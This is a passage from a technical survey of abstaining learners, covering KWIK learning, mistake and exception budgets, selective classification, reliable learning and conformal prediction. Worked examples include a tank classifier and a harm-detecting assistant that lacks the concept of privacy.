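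The factor c₂ remains because an agent cannot be expected to match a policy that spends most of its time where ν puts little probability. The authors suggest choosing ν from expert demonstrations, knowledge of the task or a desired trajectory.

The guarantee also requires a model with a low error on the data, which a designer can check much more easily than a claim about D. If the models are deterministic, for instance, the designer can just count how many sampled outcomes the best model gets wrong. No sample can put an upper limit on D, because D is a maximum over all inputs and the sample may not include the worst one. However, a model with a low average error may still have a large error on a particular input.

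### Known and unknown error levels

The magnification of D also affects bandit problems. A common method computes an interval for each action's payoff and picks the action with the highest upper bound. Under realizability, the intervals have to allow only for noise and missing data, so they shrink as data accumulate. If the payoffs may differ from a linear function by up to D, the program must also widen the intervals to cover that error. With the least-squares estimate described above, adding a term of (1 + √n)D is enough, where n is the number of stored labels.

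The lower bound holds for every choice of intervals. Suppose there are 268,337 actions, described by the nearly perpendicular lists of 200 numbers from the spike example. One action gives a reward of 3D, and the rest give zero. The program learns almost nothing about the untried actions from a reward of zero. If the good action is equally likely to be any of them, the program takes 134,169 trials on average to find it, and loses 3D on every trial before that.

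Setting D too low can be more damaging, because the interval for the best action may then lie entirely below its true payoff, and the program may never try that action again. If D is too high, the program treats real differences as possible approximation errors, so it may settle for a worse action than necessary.

If the class is finite and the labels are noise-free, the learner can avoid this problem because it does not need D. For each hypothesis h, it records the largest error so far, e(h), which starts at zero. On a new input, it places an interval around each hypothesis's prediction, extending 2e(h) + ε in both directions. If all the intervals share a point, the learner predicts that point. Otherwise it outputs ⊥.

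The closest hypothesis never has a recorded error above D, so the learner's answer is within 2D + ε of that hypothesis's prediction and within 3D + ε of the target. If two intervals do not overlap, the label lies outside at least one of them, and the recorded error of that interval's hypothesis more than doubles. With outputs between 0 and 1, each hypothesis's error can double in this way fewer than log₂(1 + 1/ε) times. For 90 hypotheses and an ε of 0.01, the learner outputs ⊥ at most 540 times, compared with 89 for enumeration under realizability.

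The designer still does not know how accurate the answers are, because the guaranteed error bound is 3D + ε and the labels show only that D is at least as large as the smallest recorded error.

Another line of research aims to find the best policy in a given class, even if no policy in that class is optimal, without modelling the environment accurately. This goal does not require a value for D, but *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) describes a policy class for which an agent that learns by acting needs more than polynomially many samples to reach it. A later thesis, *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), pursues the same goal. The guarantee requires only that the agent do about as well as the best policy in the class, so a harmful policy can meet it if every policy in the class is harmful.

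### A missing concept makes D large

Agnostic KWIK learning is useful when some hypothesis is nearly right on every input. A physical model that leaves out a little friction may meet this condition, as may a cost formula that rounds its weights. The condition usually fails when the hypothesis class lacks a relevant concept.

In the tank example, the label is 1 for a Soviet tank and 0 for an American one. The brightness rule predicts 1 for an American tank in sunshine, and the foliage rule predicts 1 for an American tank in a wood, so each rule is off by 1 on some pictures. D is therefore 1, however rare such pictures are, and a guarantee of accuracy within 2D allows any prediction between 0 and 1.

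If the designer gives the learner this correct value of D, the learner also stops asking questions. The two rules never differ by more than 1, which is less than 2D, so the learner answers with the midpoint on every picture. Where the rules disagree, it answers 0.5, which looks uncertain, but for the American tank in a sunlit wood, both rules predict 1 and the learner gives a confident wrong answer. Even a D of 0.5 would prevent every ⊥.

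If the designer instead assumes that D is 0.1, the learner requests a label when the rules disagree, but a single label can leave it with only the brightness rule, as in plain enumeration. The learner that does not need to know D can also end up following the brightness rule. Its later errors of 1 are within its guarantee, which allows errors of up to 3D + ε, here more than 3.

The same problem arises with an assistant that has learned about harm from cases of injury and financial loss. Its best rule may match people's judgments perfectly on thousands of ordinary requests but put the probability of harm near 0 for publishing a friend's diary, where the right value is near 1. That one request makes D almost 1 for this rule, even though it is wrong about very few inputs.

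## Allowing a fixed number of mistakes or exceptions

The approximation error D measures how far a rule can be from the truth, but not how often it is wrong. For yes-or-no questions, where every wrong answer is off by the same amount, counting errors makes more sense. A designer can limit the number of wrong answers the learner gives, or the number of inputs on which the best hypothesis is wrong.

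In 2010, Sayedi and colleagues studied learners that may make up to k mistakes. They still assume that H contains the target. When k = 0, this is KWIK learning, except that the learner sees the correct label after every answer, not only after ⊥.

### Fewer questions in exchange for mistakes

Enumeration outputs ⊥ even if only one remaining hypothesis disagrees with the rest. A learner that is still allowed a mistake can instead predict the label that most hypotheses give. This avoids a ⊥ and uses up a mistake only if the prediction is wrong, in which case the true label rules out every hypothesis in the majority and leaves only the few that disagreed.

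The algorithm of Sayedi and colleagues therefore outputs ⊥ only when the minority is large. Suppose H has 1,000,000 hypotheses and the learner may make two mistakes:

1. Before its first mistake, the learner outputs ⊥ if the minority has more than 10,000 members. Each ⊥ eliminates more than 10,000 hypotheses, so there can be at most 100 of them.
2. A first mistake leaves at most 10,000 hypotheses. The learner now outputs ⊥ if the minority has more than 100 members, which can again happen at most 100 times.
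3. A second mistake leaves at most 100 hypotheses. The learner has used up its budget and switches to enumeration, which needs at most 99 more ⊥s.

The total is at most 299, compared with 999,999 for enumeration alone. In general, a learner with a budget of k mistakes needs at most

(k + 1) |H|^(1/(k+1))

For a million hypotheses, the bound on the number of ⊥ ("I don't know") answers is 2,000 if the learner is allowed one mistake and 60 if it is allowed five. A learner allowed 19 mistakes needs no ⊥s, because it can always predict what the majority of the remaining hypotheses predict, and each mistake then eliminates at least half of them.

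A well-known puzzle with the same structure asks how to find the highest floor of a 100-floor building from which an egg survives a fall, using two identical eggs. Someone with only one egg would have to try every floor from the bottom up, because the search ends when the egg breaks. With two, they can drop the first egg from floor 14, then 27, then 39 and so on, with each step one floor shorter than the last. When it breaks, they use the second egg to test the floors they skipped. The whole search takes at most 14 drops. The floors correspond to hypotheses and each broken egg to a mistake, except that the last egg corresponds to enumeration, when the learner has no mistakes left. A budget of k mistakes is therefore like having k + 1 eggs. Shortening the steps, as in the puzzle, reduces the limit for one mistake from 2,000 ⊥s to about 1,414.

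The learner can benefit from a mistake only if it finds out that it made one. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (2021) notes that this relaxed version of KWIK needs a label whether or not the learner abstains. If labels came only after an abstention (⊥), a learner that always answers "no" to the combination lock could reject the right code any number of times.

### Efficient algorithms for particular classes

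Counting the majority takes too long if H is very large. For some classes, Sayedi and colleagues found faster methods. Suppose a person is allergic to some of 40 foods and reacts to any meal that contains at least one of them. There are 2⁴⁰ possible sets of allergies, and a KWIK learner may need more than a million ⊥s, as it does for conjunctions. Their learner sorts the foods into harmful, harmless and untested. If a meal contains a food known to be harmful, it predicts a reaction, and if all the foods are known to be harmless, it predicts none. Otherwise, it counts the untested foods:

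- If there is one, it outputs ⊥, and the label shows whether that food is harmful.
- If there are two or more, it predicts a reaction. If there is none, all of them are harmless.

Each ⊥ settles one food and each mistake settles at least two, so the learner makes at most 20 mistakes, and at most 40 mistakes and ⊥s combined. All its mistakes are false alarms, which is convenient for a safety system, but the learner discovers that an alarm was false only if someone eats the meal.

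For this kind of rule with n foods, *Learning Disjunctions* (Demaine and Zadimoghaddam, 2013) shows that an efficient learner can keep its mistakes below any fixed fraction of n while the number of ⊥s grows only in proportion to n. But it also shows that if the number of mistakes has to grow more slowly than n/log n, the number of ⊥s must grow faster than any polynomial in n.

Sayedi and colleagues replace counting with sampling for linear rules that separate the "yes" and "no" inputs by a clear margin. Their learner draws random rules from those that fit the labels so far to estimate what share of the fitting rules predicts each answer. It outputs ⊥ only if neither share is small.

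### The exact cost of a mistake budget

The bound of Sayedi and colleagues depends only on the size of H, although classes of the same size can require very different numbers of ⊥s. With one mistake allowed, a lock with a million codes needs no ⊥s, but finding the right floor in a million-floor building may take more than a thousand drops. In *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, Zhang and Chaudhuri give a measure that is exact for each class. It counts the rounds in which the learner either makes a mistake or outputs ⊥.

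The measure extends the older Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force when the learner must always predict. Both measures model learning as a game that the adversary plans in advance as a tree. Each branching point is an input, its two branches are the possible labels, and each endpoint is a hypothesis that fits all the labels on the path to it.

If the learner makes a prediction, the adversary takes the opposite branch, so the prediction is wrong. In the extended version, the adversary also decides at each branching point which branch to take if the learner outputs ⊥. The extended Littlestone dimension for a limit of k mistakes is the largest m for which the adversary has a tree where every path with at most k mistakes contains at least m rounds in which the learner makes a mistake or outputs ⊥.

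Their example is a class of four threshold rules, which could describe a shelf that holds up to 1, 2, 3 or 4 kg. The learner has to say whether the shelf will hold a given weight. When the learner is allowed no mistakes, the adversary starts with 2 kg. The learner has to output ⊥, and the adversary reveals that the shelf holds. The same happens with 3 kg. The adversary then shows 4 kg, and the learner has to output ⊥ a third time.

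If the learner may make one mistake, this plan no longer works, because the learner can predict that the shelf will hold 2 kg. If it doesn't, the limit must be 1 kg and the game ends after one mistake. The adversary does better to start with 3 kg, which splits the four hypotheses in half. Whether the learner outputs ⊥ or predicts wrongly, two hypotheses remain and the adversary can force one more ⊥ or mistake. The extended Littlestone dimension of this class is therefore 3 for k = 0 and 2 for k = 1. Allowing more mistakes doesn't reduce it further.

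Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that no deterministic learner with a budget of k can guarantee fewer costly rounds than this number, and they give an algorithm that achieves it. On each input where the remaining hypotheses disagree, the algorithm works out the worst outcome of answering "yes", "no" and ⊥, and chooses the answer whose worst outcome is best. This can take a lot of computation.

The threshold example also shows how bad the worst case can be. Let N(t, j) be the number of ways to choose at most j out of t rounds. For a class of threshold rules, the extended Littlestone dimension is the largest t for which

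N(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|

No other class with the same number of hypotheses has a higher value. With a million hypotheses, the worst case is therefore 1,413 costly rounds if one mistake is allowed and 181 if two are. These figures are somewhat below the simpler formula's limits of 2,000 and 300.

### Exceptions to the best hypothesis

All this still assumes realizability. Zhang and Chaudhuri then let the target differ from some hypothesis in H on up to l inputs, where l is the exception bound. The exceptions can be any inputs, and the learner is not told which.

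This would have helped in the run where enumeration deleted the foliage rule after a single exception and kept the worse brightness rule. Suppose instead that the learner sees every label, allows each rule one exception, and may make one mistake. It outputs ⊥ when the surviving rules disagree, and it deletes a rule only when that rule is wrong about a second input. In that run, it outputs ⊥ for the first two pictures and can answer the rest correctly because they have the same features as the second. If one of the two rules has at most one exception, this learner outputs ⊥ or makes a mistake in at most three rounds.

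The mistake budget is essential here. Suppose H contains only one hypothesis, that every request to an assistant is harmless, and that this is true with at most l exceptions. The learner may make k mistakes, where k is less than l. In every round, the adversary shows a new request and chooses the label as follows:

| Learner's answer | True label | Mistake? | Uses up an exception? |
|---|---|---|---|
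| "Harmless" | Harmful | Yes | Yes |
| "Harmful" | Harmless | Yes | No |
| ⊥ | Harmless | No | No |

Every prediction is a mistake, so the learner can make at most k predictions. After those, the adversary has used at most k exceptions and still has at least one left. Any new request after that could be the exception, so the learner has to keep outputting ⊥ on new requests forever, even though every label it receives this way confirms its hypothesis.

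Adding hypotheses does not help, because the adversary can pick any one of them and play the same way. The argument holds only if the supply of new inputs is unlimited. If there are only N possible inputs, the learner may have to ask about all N.

With l = 1 and k = 0, this means that a single possible exception makes it impossible to combine zero mistakes with a finite limit on questions. Enumeration would never ask anything if the one hypothesis were certain to be right, but if it may be wrong about one unknown request, a learner that must not make mistakes has to ask about every new request. A designer who wants the KWIK guarantee for a concept such as harm therefore needs a hypothesis that matches people's judgments on every request.

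Raising the mistake budget to l removes the difficulty for a single hypothesis, because the learner can always follow that hypothesis, makes at most l mistakes and never needs to ask. But those mistakes fall on the exceptions, the unusual cases that safety researchers wanted the learner to ask about.

### How many questions remain

For a finite class and a budget of at least l, Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm has at most

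e(k + 1) |H|^(1/(k+1−l))

costly rounds, where e is about 2.718. It works by adding to H every rule that differs from one of the original hypotheses on at most l inputs. The target is then in the enlarged class, so the algorithm for the realizable case applies. The enlarged class is infinite if there are infinitely many inputs, but the number of costly rounds is still finite.

The proof compares two counts. To force t costly rounds, the adversary needs a tree that allows at least N(t, k + 1) different sequences of labels. A hypothesis without exceptions produces only one sequence on a given tree, and one with up to l exceptions produces at most N(t, l). The adversary can therefore succeed only if

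N(t, k + 1) ≤ |H| · N(t, l)

For large t, the left side grows like t^(k+1) and the right side like t^l. If k is at least l, the left side eventually exceeds the right, which limits t. If k is less than l, the left side may never exceed the right.

For a million hypotheses and up to two exceptions, the figures are:

| Mistakes allowed | Worst case without exceptions | Formula for two exceptions | Inequality for two exceptions |
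|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | No limit | No limit |
| 1 | 1,413 | No limit | No limit |
| 2 | 181 | 8.2 million | 3.0 million |
| 3 | 70 | 10,900 | 3,465 |
| 5 | 31 | 516 | 140 |

The last two columns are both upper bounds on the number of costly rounds. The inequality gives lower figures because the formula simplifies it.

With l exceptions and k mistakes, the number of hypotheses has the same exponent as with no exceptions and k − l mistakes. In effect, the learner has to reserve l mistakes for the exceptions, and only the remaining k − l reduce the number of questions. With two allowed mistakes and two possible exceptions, none remain, so the limit on questions is still in the millions.

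At the other extreme, a learner with a large enough budget never has to ask. By the same inequality, 28 mistakes are enough for a million hypotheses with two exceptions, compared with 19 without exceptions. *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (2025) uses a simpler method that needs a larger budget. It considers an adversary that gives at most η false labels, which has the same effect as η exceptions. The method takes a learner that makes at most M mistakes when all labels are true and restarts it whenever it makes M + 1. Each restart requires at least one new false label, so the total is at most (M + 1)(η + 1) − 1. For M = 19 and η = 2, that is 59 mistakes.

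Zhang and Chaudhuri also show that their condition covers prediction with expert advice when the best expert makes at most l mistakes. If each input includes the round number, no input occurs twice, so each of the expert's mistakes is one exception. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) studies this problem for learners that cannot output ⊥.

### Infinite classes and randomized learners

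An infinite class can have a finite Littlestone dimension d. One example is the class of rules that classify at most d requests as harmful and all others as harmless. With l exceptions, up to l + d requests can be harmful, so the adversary can use the same strategy as before against any learner allowed fewer than l + d mistakes. For this class, a designer must therefore allow at least l + d mistakes to keep the number of questions finite.

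If the budget is at least l + d, Zhang and Chaudhuri's algorithm has at most

(k + 1) e^((2k+2)/(k+1−l−d))

costly rounds for any class with Littlestone dimension d. With d = 3 and l = 2, the limit is about 980,000 for a budget of 5 and about 370 for a budget of 11.

The impossibility result still holds if the learner randomizes its answers. Suppose the learner chooses a probability for each answer, the adversary sees these probabilities before choosing the label, and the budget limits the expected number of mistakes. Suppose also that there is a single hypothesis with up to two exceptions, and that the budget is one expected mistake. The adversary contradicts the hypothesis whenever the learner follows it with a probability above one half, and confirms it otherwise. Each contradiction adds more than half an expected mistake, so a second would exceed the budget. In every other round, the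 learner must put at least half of its probability on ⊥ or the opposite answer. The opposite answer is wrong in these rounds, so the learner can't choose it often, and the expected number of ⊥s grows without limit.

### When exceptions are a good model

Counting exceptions suits rules that are almost always right but occasionally badly wrong. If a rule for harm fails on only one particular request, an exception bound of l = 1 covers it. But the designer must know l in advance, because the budget must be at least l.

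A missing concept usually causes more than a few exceptions. In the simplified tank example, the brightness rule is wrong on four of the eight pictures. With actual photographs, almost every new picture of an American tank in sunshine is another exception, so no fixed l is large enough. A rule for harm that overlooks privacy has the same problem, because each diary, letter or medical record that someone might publish is a separate input.

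### A price for each mistake

A designer can penalize each mistake instead of fixing the number allowed. *Online Learning with Abstention* notes that its model, which penalizes both mistakes and ⊥s, is very close to allowing a fixed number of mistakes if the penalty for a mistake depends suitably on the length of the run.

Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, examines when abstaining is worthwhile for a given penalty, assuming that inputs are drawn at random and the target is in H. The penalty comes from a scoring rule for language models. With a confidence threshold of 90%, a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −9, so answering is worthwhile only if the answer is at least 90% likely to be right. Compared with a perfect score, an abstention loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 10.

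Jiang proves that abstaining gives no advantage in the worst case at thresholds up to 50%. Above 50%, the advantage depends on the class. For threshold rules such as the one for the shelf, abstaining reduces the loss by a factor proportional to the penalty for an error. For intervals with two unknown ends, it reduces the loss only by a constant factor once there are enough examples, however high the penalty.

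The difference resembles the one between large and small minorities in the algorithm of Sayedi and colleagues. Abstaining helps most when the answer is close to a coin flip, as it may be for a weight between the heaviest that held and the lightest that did not. It helps little when the answer is almost certainly "no" because only one of many hypotheses predicts "yes", as with the combination lock.

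Forbidding errors can again require far more examples than penalizing them. No finite number of examples is enough to learn rectangles in the plane without any errors, but a finite number is enough for any finite penalty on errors.

### Random inputs mixed with adversarial ones

Another group of recent papers weakens the adversary. If the shelf's limit can be any real number, an adversary can keep choosing a weight between the heaviest the shelf has held and the lightest it has not. The learner then makes a mistake or says "I don't know" infinitely many times, whatever finite number of mistakes it is allowed, even if realizability holds. With random inputs, threshold rules are easy to learn.

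Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty proposed a model between these extremes in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023). Inputs come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary can insert any number of its own. The learner never finds out which inputs the adversary inserted. Every mistake counts against the learner, but a ⊥ counts only if the input came from the distribution. All labels are correct, and the target is in H.

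The results depend on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. For threshold rules it is 1, because no threshold rule says that a shelf holds 3 kg but not 2 kg. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give a learner for the case in which the distribution is known. For a class of VC dimension d and a run of T rounds, the designer chooses a number β, and the learner has at most

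d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes and, on average, 2T/β ⊥s that count.

For threshold rules and a million rounds, this means at most 48 mistakes and an average of two ⊥s if β is a million, or at most 24 mistakes and an average of 2,000 ⊥s if β is 1,000.

The learner keeps a numerical measure of the remaining ambiguity. It outputs ⊥ if more than three quarters of it would remain whichever label is correct. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more ambiguity, so a mistake always removes at least a quarter. Sayedi and colleagues used the same principle of answering only when a mistake would be informative.

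If the distribution is unknown, the learner does much worse. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first algorithm that works for every class with finite VC dimension d, provided the adversary fixes its inputs in advance. When the algorithm is set to balance mistakes against ⊥s, both grow roughly like T^(3/4) over T rounds. Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to the order of √(dT). For threshold rules and a million rounds, that is about 1,000, ignoring constants.

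No algorithm can do substantially better for every class. Edelman and Goel had already shown in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) that a total on the order of √T is unavoidable for some classes of VC dimension 1. As an analogy for their argument, suppose a million inputs arrive in 1,000 batches, and each batch is a new combination lock with about 1,000 codes. A learner that always says "no" makes about one mistake per batch, or 1,000 in total. A learner that outputs ⊥ until it has seen the right code does so hundreds of times per batch. Only one batch comes from the fixed distribution, so only its ⊥s count, but the learner cannot tell which batch that is.

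These guarantees still need a correct hypothesis. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025), a master's thesis, takes a first step towards relaxing this requirement by allowing errors in the labels. Its guarantees cover only threshold rules, and the errors are random flips of a true threshold's labels, so the learner can recover the right rule by collecting more labels. It could not do this if the exceptions were a real part of the concept.

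## Abstention guarantees that do not need a correct hypothesis

When H contains no correct hypothesis, agreement among hypotheses no longer shows that an answer is right. A designer who wants to keep ⊥ then has to accept a weaker guarantee. It might be that the learner does as well as the best hypothesis in H, avoids one particular kind of error, is right at a certain average rate, or keeps its total penalty low. Most of these guarantees also require inputs drawn at random from a fixed distribution, which KWIK learning does not require.

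### Matching the best hypothesis

El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), showed that a learner can match the best hypothesis in H without knowing which one it is, provided it may abstain on some inputs. The best hypothesis is the one with the lowest error rate over the distribution of inputs. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, developed the method further under the name "low-error selective strategy", or LESS. It resembles enumeration but does not delete a hypothesis for a single error:

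1. The learner receives m labelled examples and finds the hypothesis that makes the fewest errors on them.
2. It keeps every hypothesis whose training error rate is within a certain margin of the lowest one.
3. On a new input, it answers if all the hypotheses it kept agree. Otherwise it outputs ⊥.

Suppose every hypothesis's training error rate is within σ of its true error rate, which is very likely if m is large. The best hypothesis has the lowest true error rate, so its training error rate is at most 2σ above the lowest training error rate. A margin of 2σ therefore keeps the best hypothesis, and whenever all the remaining hypotheses agree, the learner gives the same answer as the best one. This is the accuracy proof for enumeration, with the best hypothesis in place of the target.

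With two hypotheses, 10,000 examples and a 5% failure probability, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 3 percentage points. Larger classes need a wider margin. For threshold rules, such as the one for the shelf, the formula that Wiener and El-Yaniv use gives 21 points with 10,000 examples and 2.4 points with a million.

The learner gives a wrong answer instead of outputting ⊥ wherever the best hypothesis is wrong and the other hypotheses it has kept agree with the best one. Suppose the tank classifier again has only the brightness and foliage rules, which are wrong about 2% and 4% of 10,000 training pictures. Both rules are within the margin, so the learner keeps both and outputs ⊥ when they disagree. When it sees an American tank in a sunlit wood, both rules give "Soviet", and so does the learner. With a million training pictures, the margin shrinks to 0.3 points and the learner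 drops the foliage rule. From then on it never outputs ⊥, and it classifies every American tank in sunshine as Soviet. The guarantee still holds, because brightness is the best rule the learner has.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, object that matching the best hypothesis in H on every answered input is a restrictive requirement, and not always a desirable one, since that hypothesis may differ from the best possible classifier.

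*Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) considers a designer who wants to match the best hypothesis in H but knows only that its training error is at most ν. If two hypotheses in H meet this bound but disagree on an input, either could be the best, so no learner can guarantee a matching answer there without further assumptions.

The number of ⊥s depends on how the good hypotheses differ. When two yes-or-no rules disagree, one of them is wrong, so two rules with error rates of 1% disagree on at most 2% of inputs. But a large class may contain many such rules, each differing from the best one on different inputs, and the learner abstains on all of them. The disagreement coefficient measures this effect. For threshold rules it is 2, so the rules that differ from the best one on at most 2% of inputs together cause ⊥s on at most 4%. For many other classes it is infinite, and the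 learner may abstain far more often.

The first bounds on the number of ⊥s also assumed that any hypothesis almost as accurate as the best one gives nearly the same answers. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017) removed this assumption by using a tighter margin in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*. If the disagreement coefficient is small, their bound on the share of ⊥s is roughly the sum of a term proportional to the best hypothesis's error rate and a term that shrinks like 1/m, where m is the number of training examples. A learner with a poor hypothesis class may therefore keep abstaining however much data it receives.

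When several hypotheses tie for best, these guarantees also require the learner's predictions to agree with all of them, since no amount of data can show that one is better. If two rules are equally good, the learner outputs ⊥ wherever they differ, whereas the noisy union algorithm would eventually remove one of them by chance.

Wiener and El-Yaniv reduce checking whether infinitely many hypotheses agree to fitting two. The learner finds the best hypothesis that gives "yes" on the new input and the best one that gives "no". If their training errors are close, it outputs ⊥. Exact fits are hard to compute, so Wiener and El-Yaniv approximated them with support vector machines, a standard method for separating two groups of examples. On medical classification problems, this consistently worked better than the usual method of abstaining near the boundary between the groups.

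### Avoiding one kind of error

Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, in *Reliable Agnostic Learning* (2009), start from spam filters. Marking a legitimate email as spam can have serious consequences, while missing a spam message is a small nuisance. They ask for a filter that meets two conditions:

- It wrongly marks legitimate emails as spam at most a fraction ε of the time, counted over all emails.
- The share of emails that are missed spam is at most ε higher than for the best rule in H that never marks a legitimate email.

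The limit on false alarms is defined by the true labels rather than the best hypothesis's answers, so it holds even if every hypothesis in H is wrong about what spam is. For the filter to be useful, H only needs to contain a rule that is right about part of the concept. If every email that mentions a bank, a transaction and a million dollars is spam, a rule that marks only those emails never raises a false alarm, although it misses most spam.

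An assistant could use the same method to avoid calling a harmful request harmless. If H contains a rule that picks out only arithmetic questions, and these are never harmful, the assistant can help with them and treat everything else as possibly harmful. If H lacks a concept such as privacy, the assistant becomes less useful but does not give many wrong answers.

However, ε limits errors only on average over a fixed distribution. With ε = 0.001, the assistant may be wrong about one request in 1,000, so if one request in 2,000 is to publish somebody's diary, it may be wrong about every such request.

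Kalai and colleagues show how to build such a filter from any agnostic learner, meaning a method that makes nearly as few errors in total as the best hypothesis in H. They change some of the training labels and leave the learner as it is. With ε = 0.02, they keep each "spam" label with a probability of 50.5% and otherwise change it to "legitimate". Labels on legitimate emails stay the same. Calling a spam email legitimate now raises the expected error on that email by only one percentage point, from 49.5% to 50.5%, while calling a legitimate email spam raises it by 100 points. The learner therefore treats a false alarm as 100 times as bad as a missed spam message. It must be accurate to within ε²/2, here 0.0002.

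*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) lists simpler methods for practical use, such as giving legitimate emails more weight in training or marking only the emails the classifier is most confident about.

If both kinds of error matter, the learner can output "?", which means the same as ⊥. In *Distribution-Independent Reliable Learning*, Kanade and Thaler (2014) compare this learner with pairs of rules from H. A pair answers where its two rules agree and outputs "?" elsewhere. The learner may be wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs, and its rate of "?" may exceed by at most ε that of the pair that never errs and outputs "?" least often.

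In the tank example, the pair of brightness and foliage rules does not qualify because it is wrong about an American tank in a sunlit wood. If H also contains "always Soviet" and "always American", these two form a pair that never errs, but only because it never answers. The guarantee then allows a fully reliable learner to output "?" on every picture, whereas LESS gives wrong answers with the same inadequate rules.

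A reliable learner can also be faster than an agnostic one. For rules that output "yes" if most of n conditions hold, Kanade and Thaler's fully reliable learner takes about 2^√n steps, ignoring smaller factors in the exponent. No known agnostic learner for arbitrary distributions takes substantially fewer than 2ⁿ steps. With 100 conditions, 2^√n is about a thousand and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

*Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) compares protection against one kind of error with protection against a change in the inputs. It studies rules that output "yes" if k linear inequalities all hold, for inputs from a distribution not too different from a normal one. Its learner almost never gives a wrong "no", and the running time is a power of the number of dimensions, with an exponent that grows like log(k/ε). If the test inputs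 may instead come from any distribution, and the learner has to abstain on unfamiliar ones, the paper shows that a broad family of algorithms needs an exponent that grows like 1/ε², even for two inequalities. With k = 2 and ε = 0.01, the exponents are about 5 and 10,000, ignoring constants.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, needs no assumption about H. It turns any classifier's output into a set of possible labels. A set with one label is a definite answer, and a set with every label amounts to "I don't know". The designer chooses how often the set should contain the true label, such as 95% of the time.

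Suppose a tank classifier gives each label a probability. The designer sets aside 99 labelled pictures that the classifier did not train on and calibrates it as follows:

1. For each picture, the designer computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
2. The designer sorts the scores and takes the 95th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.72.
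3. For a new picture, the set contains every label whose score would be at most 0.72, meaning every label with a probability of at least 28%.

If the classifier gives "Soviet" a probability of 90%, the set contains only "Soviet". If it gives 60%, the set contains both labels.

The proof assumes that the 99 calibration pictures and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The new picture's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Assuming no ties, the set leaves out the true label only if the rank is 96 or higher, which happens with probability 5%. This argument does not depend on how the classifier works. A poor classifier produces high scores during calibration, so the cut-off rises and the sets become larger.

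But 95% coverage does not limit the rare, serious errors that Taylor and colleagues wanted to prevent. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests and labels them "harmful" or "harmless". Its sets may leave out the true label about 500 times. If 200 of the requests would expose somebody's private papers, the assistant may be confidently wrong about every one of them. Calibration would probably not prevent this, because only about two of the 99 calibration requests would be of this kind, and the method allows four scores above its cut-off.

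Coverage also includes the cases in which the assistant gives no definite answer, because a set with both labels always contains the correct one. If coverage is 95% and half of the sets contain both labels, all the errors fall on the other half, so about 10% of the definite answers are wrong.

A designer can ask for 99.99% coverage, but with fewer than 9,999 calibration examples, every prediction set has to contain every label. The designer can also calibrate requests about private papers separately and get 95% coverage for that group. This requires someone to think of privacy as a category, and privacy was missing from H because nobody had done so.

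Exchangeability fails when the Soviets start to disguise their tanks. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an online version that adjusts itself as the data change. After each round, it learns the true label and updates the error rate αₜ that it uses to choose the next cut-off:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, γ is a step size, and errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the true label and 0 if not. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0095 and makes the next sets larger, while each hit raises it by 0.0005. These changes balance if there is one miss for every 19 hits. If αₜ falls below 0, the set contains every label, and if it rises above 1, the set is empty. These limits keep αₜ from drifting far, so over 10,000 rounds the share of misses is between 4% and 6% for any sequence of inputs and labels.

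The guarantee needs no assumption about the inputs, but a method can achieve the same miss rate by outputting every label in 19 rounds out of 20 and no label in the remaining one. The guarantee also doesn't limit which inputs the misses fall on, and it requires the true label after every round.

### Abstention at a price

Another approach is to charge the learner for each ⊥ and compare total costs. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy charge 1 for a mistake and ½ − p for a ⊥, so that the learner's average cost, known as Chow's risk, is

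(share of wrong answers) + (½ − p) × (share of ⊥s)

The main case is a small p, such as 0.01, for which the loss for a ⊥ is 0.49, slightly below the average loss of 0.5 for a random guess. The learner's loss must be at most ε above the error rate of the best hypothesis in H, which always answers.

A calculation with two rules shows why even such a small discount helps. Suppose the learner answers where the rules agree and outputs ⊥ where they differ. On every input where they differ, exactly one rule is wrong, so their average error there is exactly one half. A ⊥ costs p less than that. The learner's cost is therefore

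(average error rate of the two rules) − p × (share of inputs on which they differ)

This guarantee holds for any target. Suppose the eight possible tank pictures are equally common, and the brightness and foliage rules each have an error rate of 50% and differ on half of the pictures. If the learner abstains when the rules differ, its average loss is 0.495 with an abstention penalty of 0.49, and 0.3 with a penalty of 0.1.

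Setting the loss for an abstention (⊥) at a fixed value below one half can greatly reduce the number of labels an active learner needs. If a threshold rule is exactly right, binary search finds it to an accuracy of ε with about log(1/ε) labels. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy cite a 2006 result by Matti Kääriäinen that a misspecified class can require on the order of 1/ε² labels, even if it contains only two rules and the labels have no noise. With the lower loss for abstaining, threshold rules need only on the order of log²(1/ε) labels for any distribution of inputs and labels.

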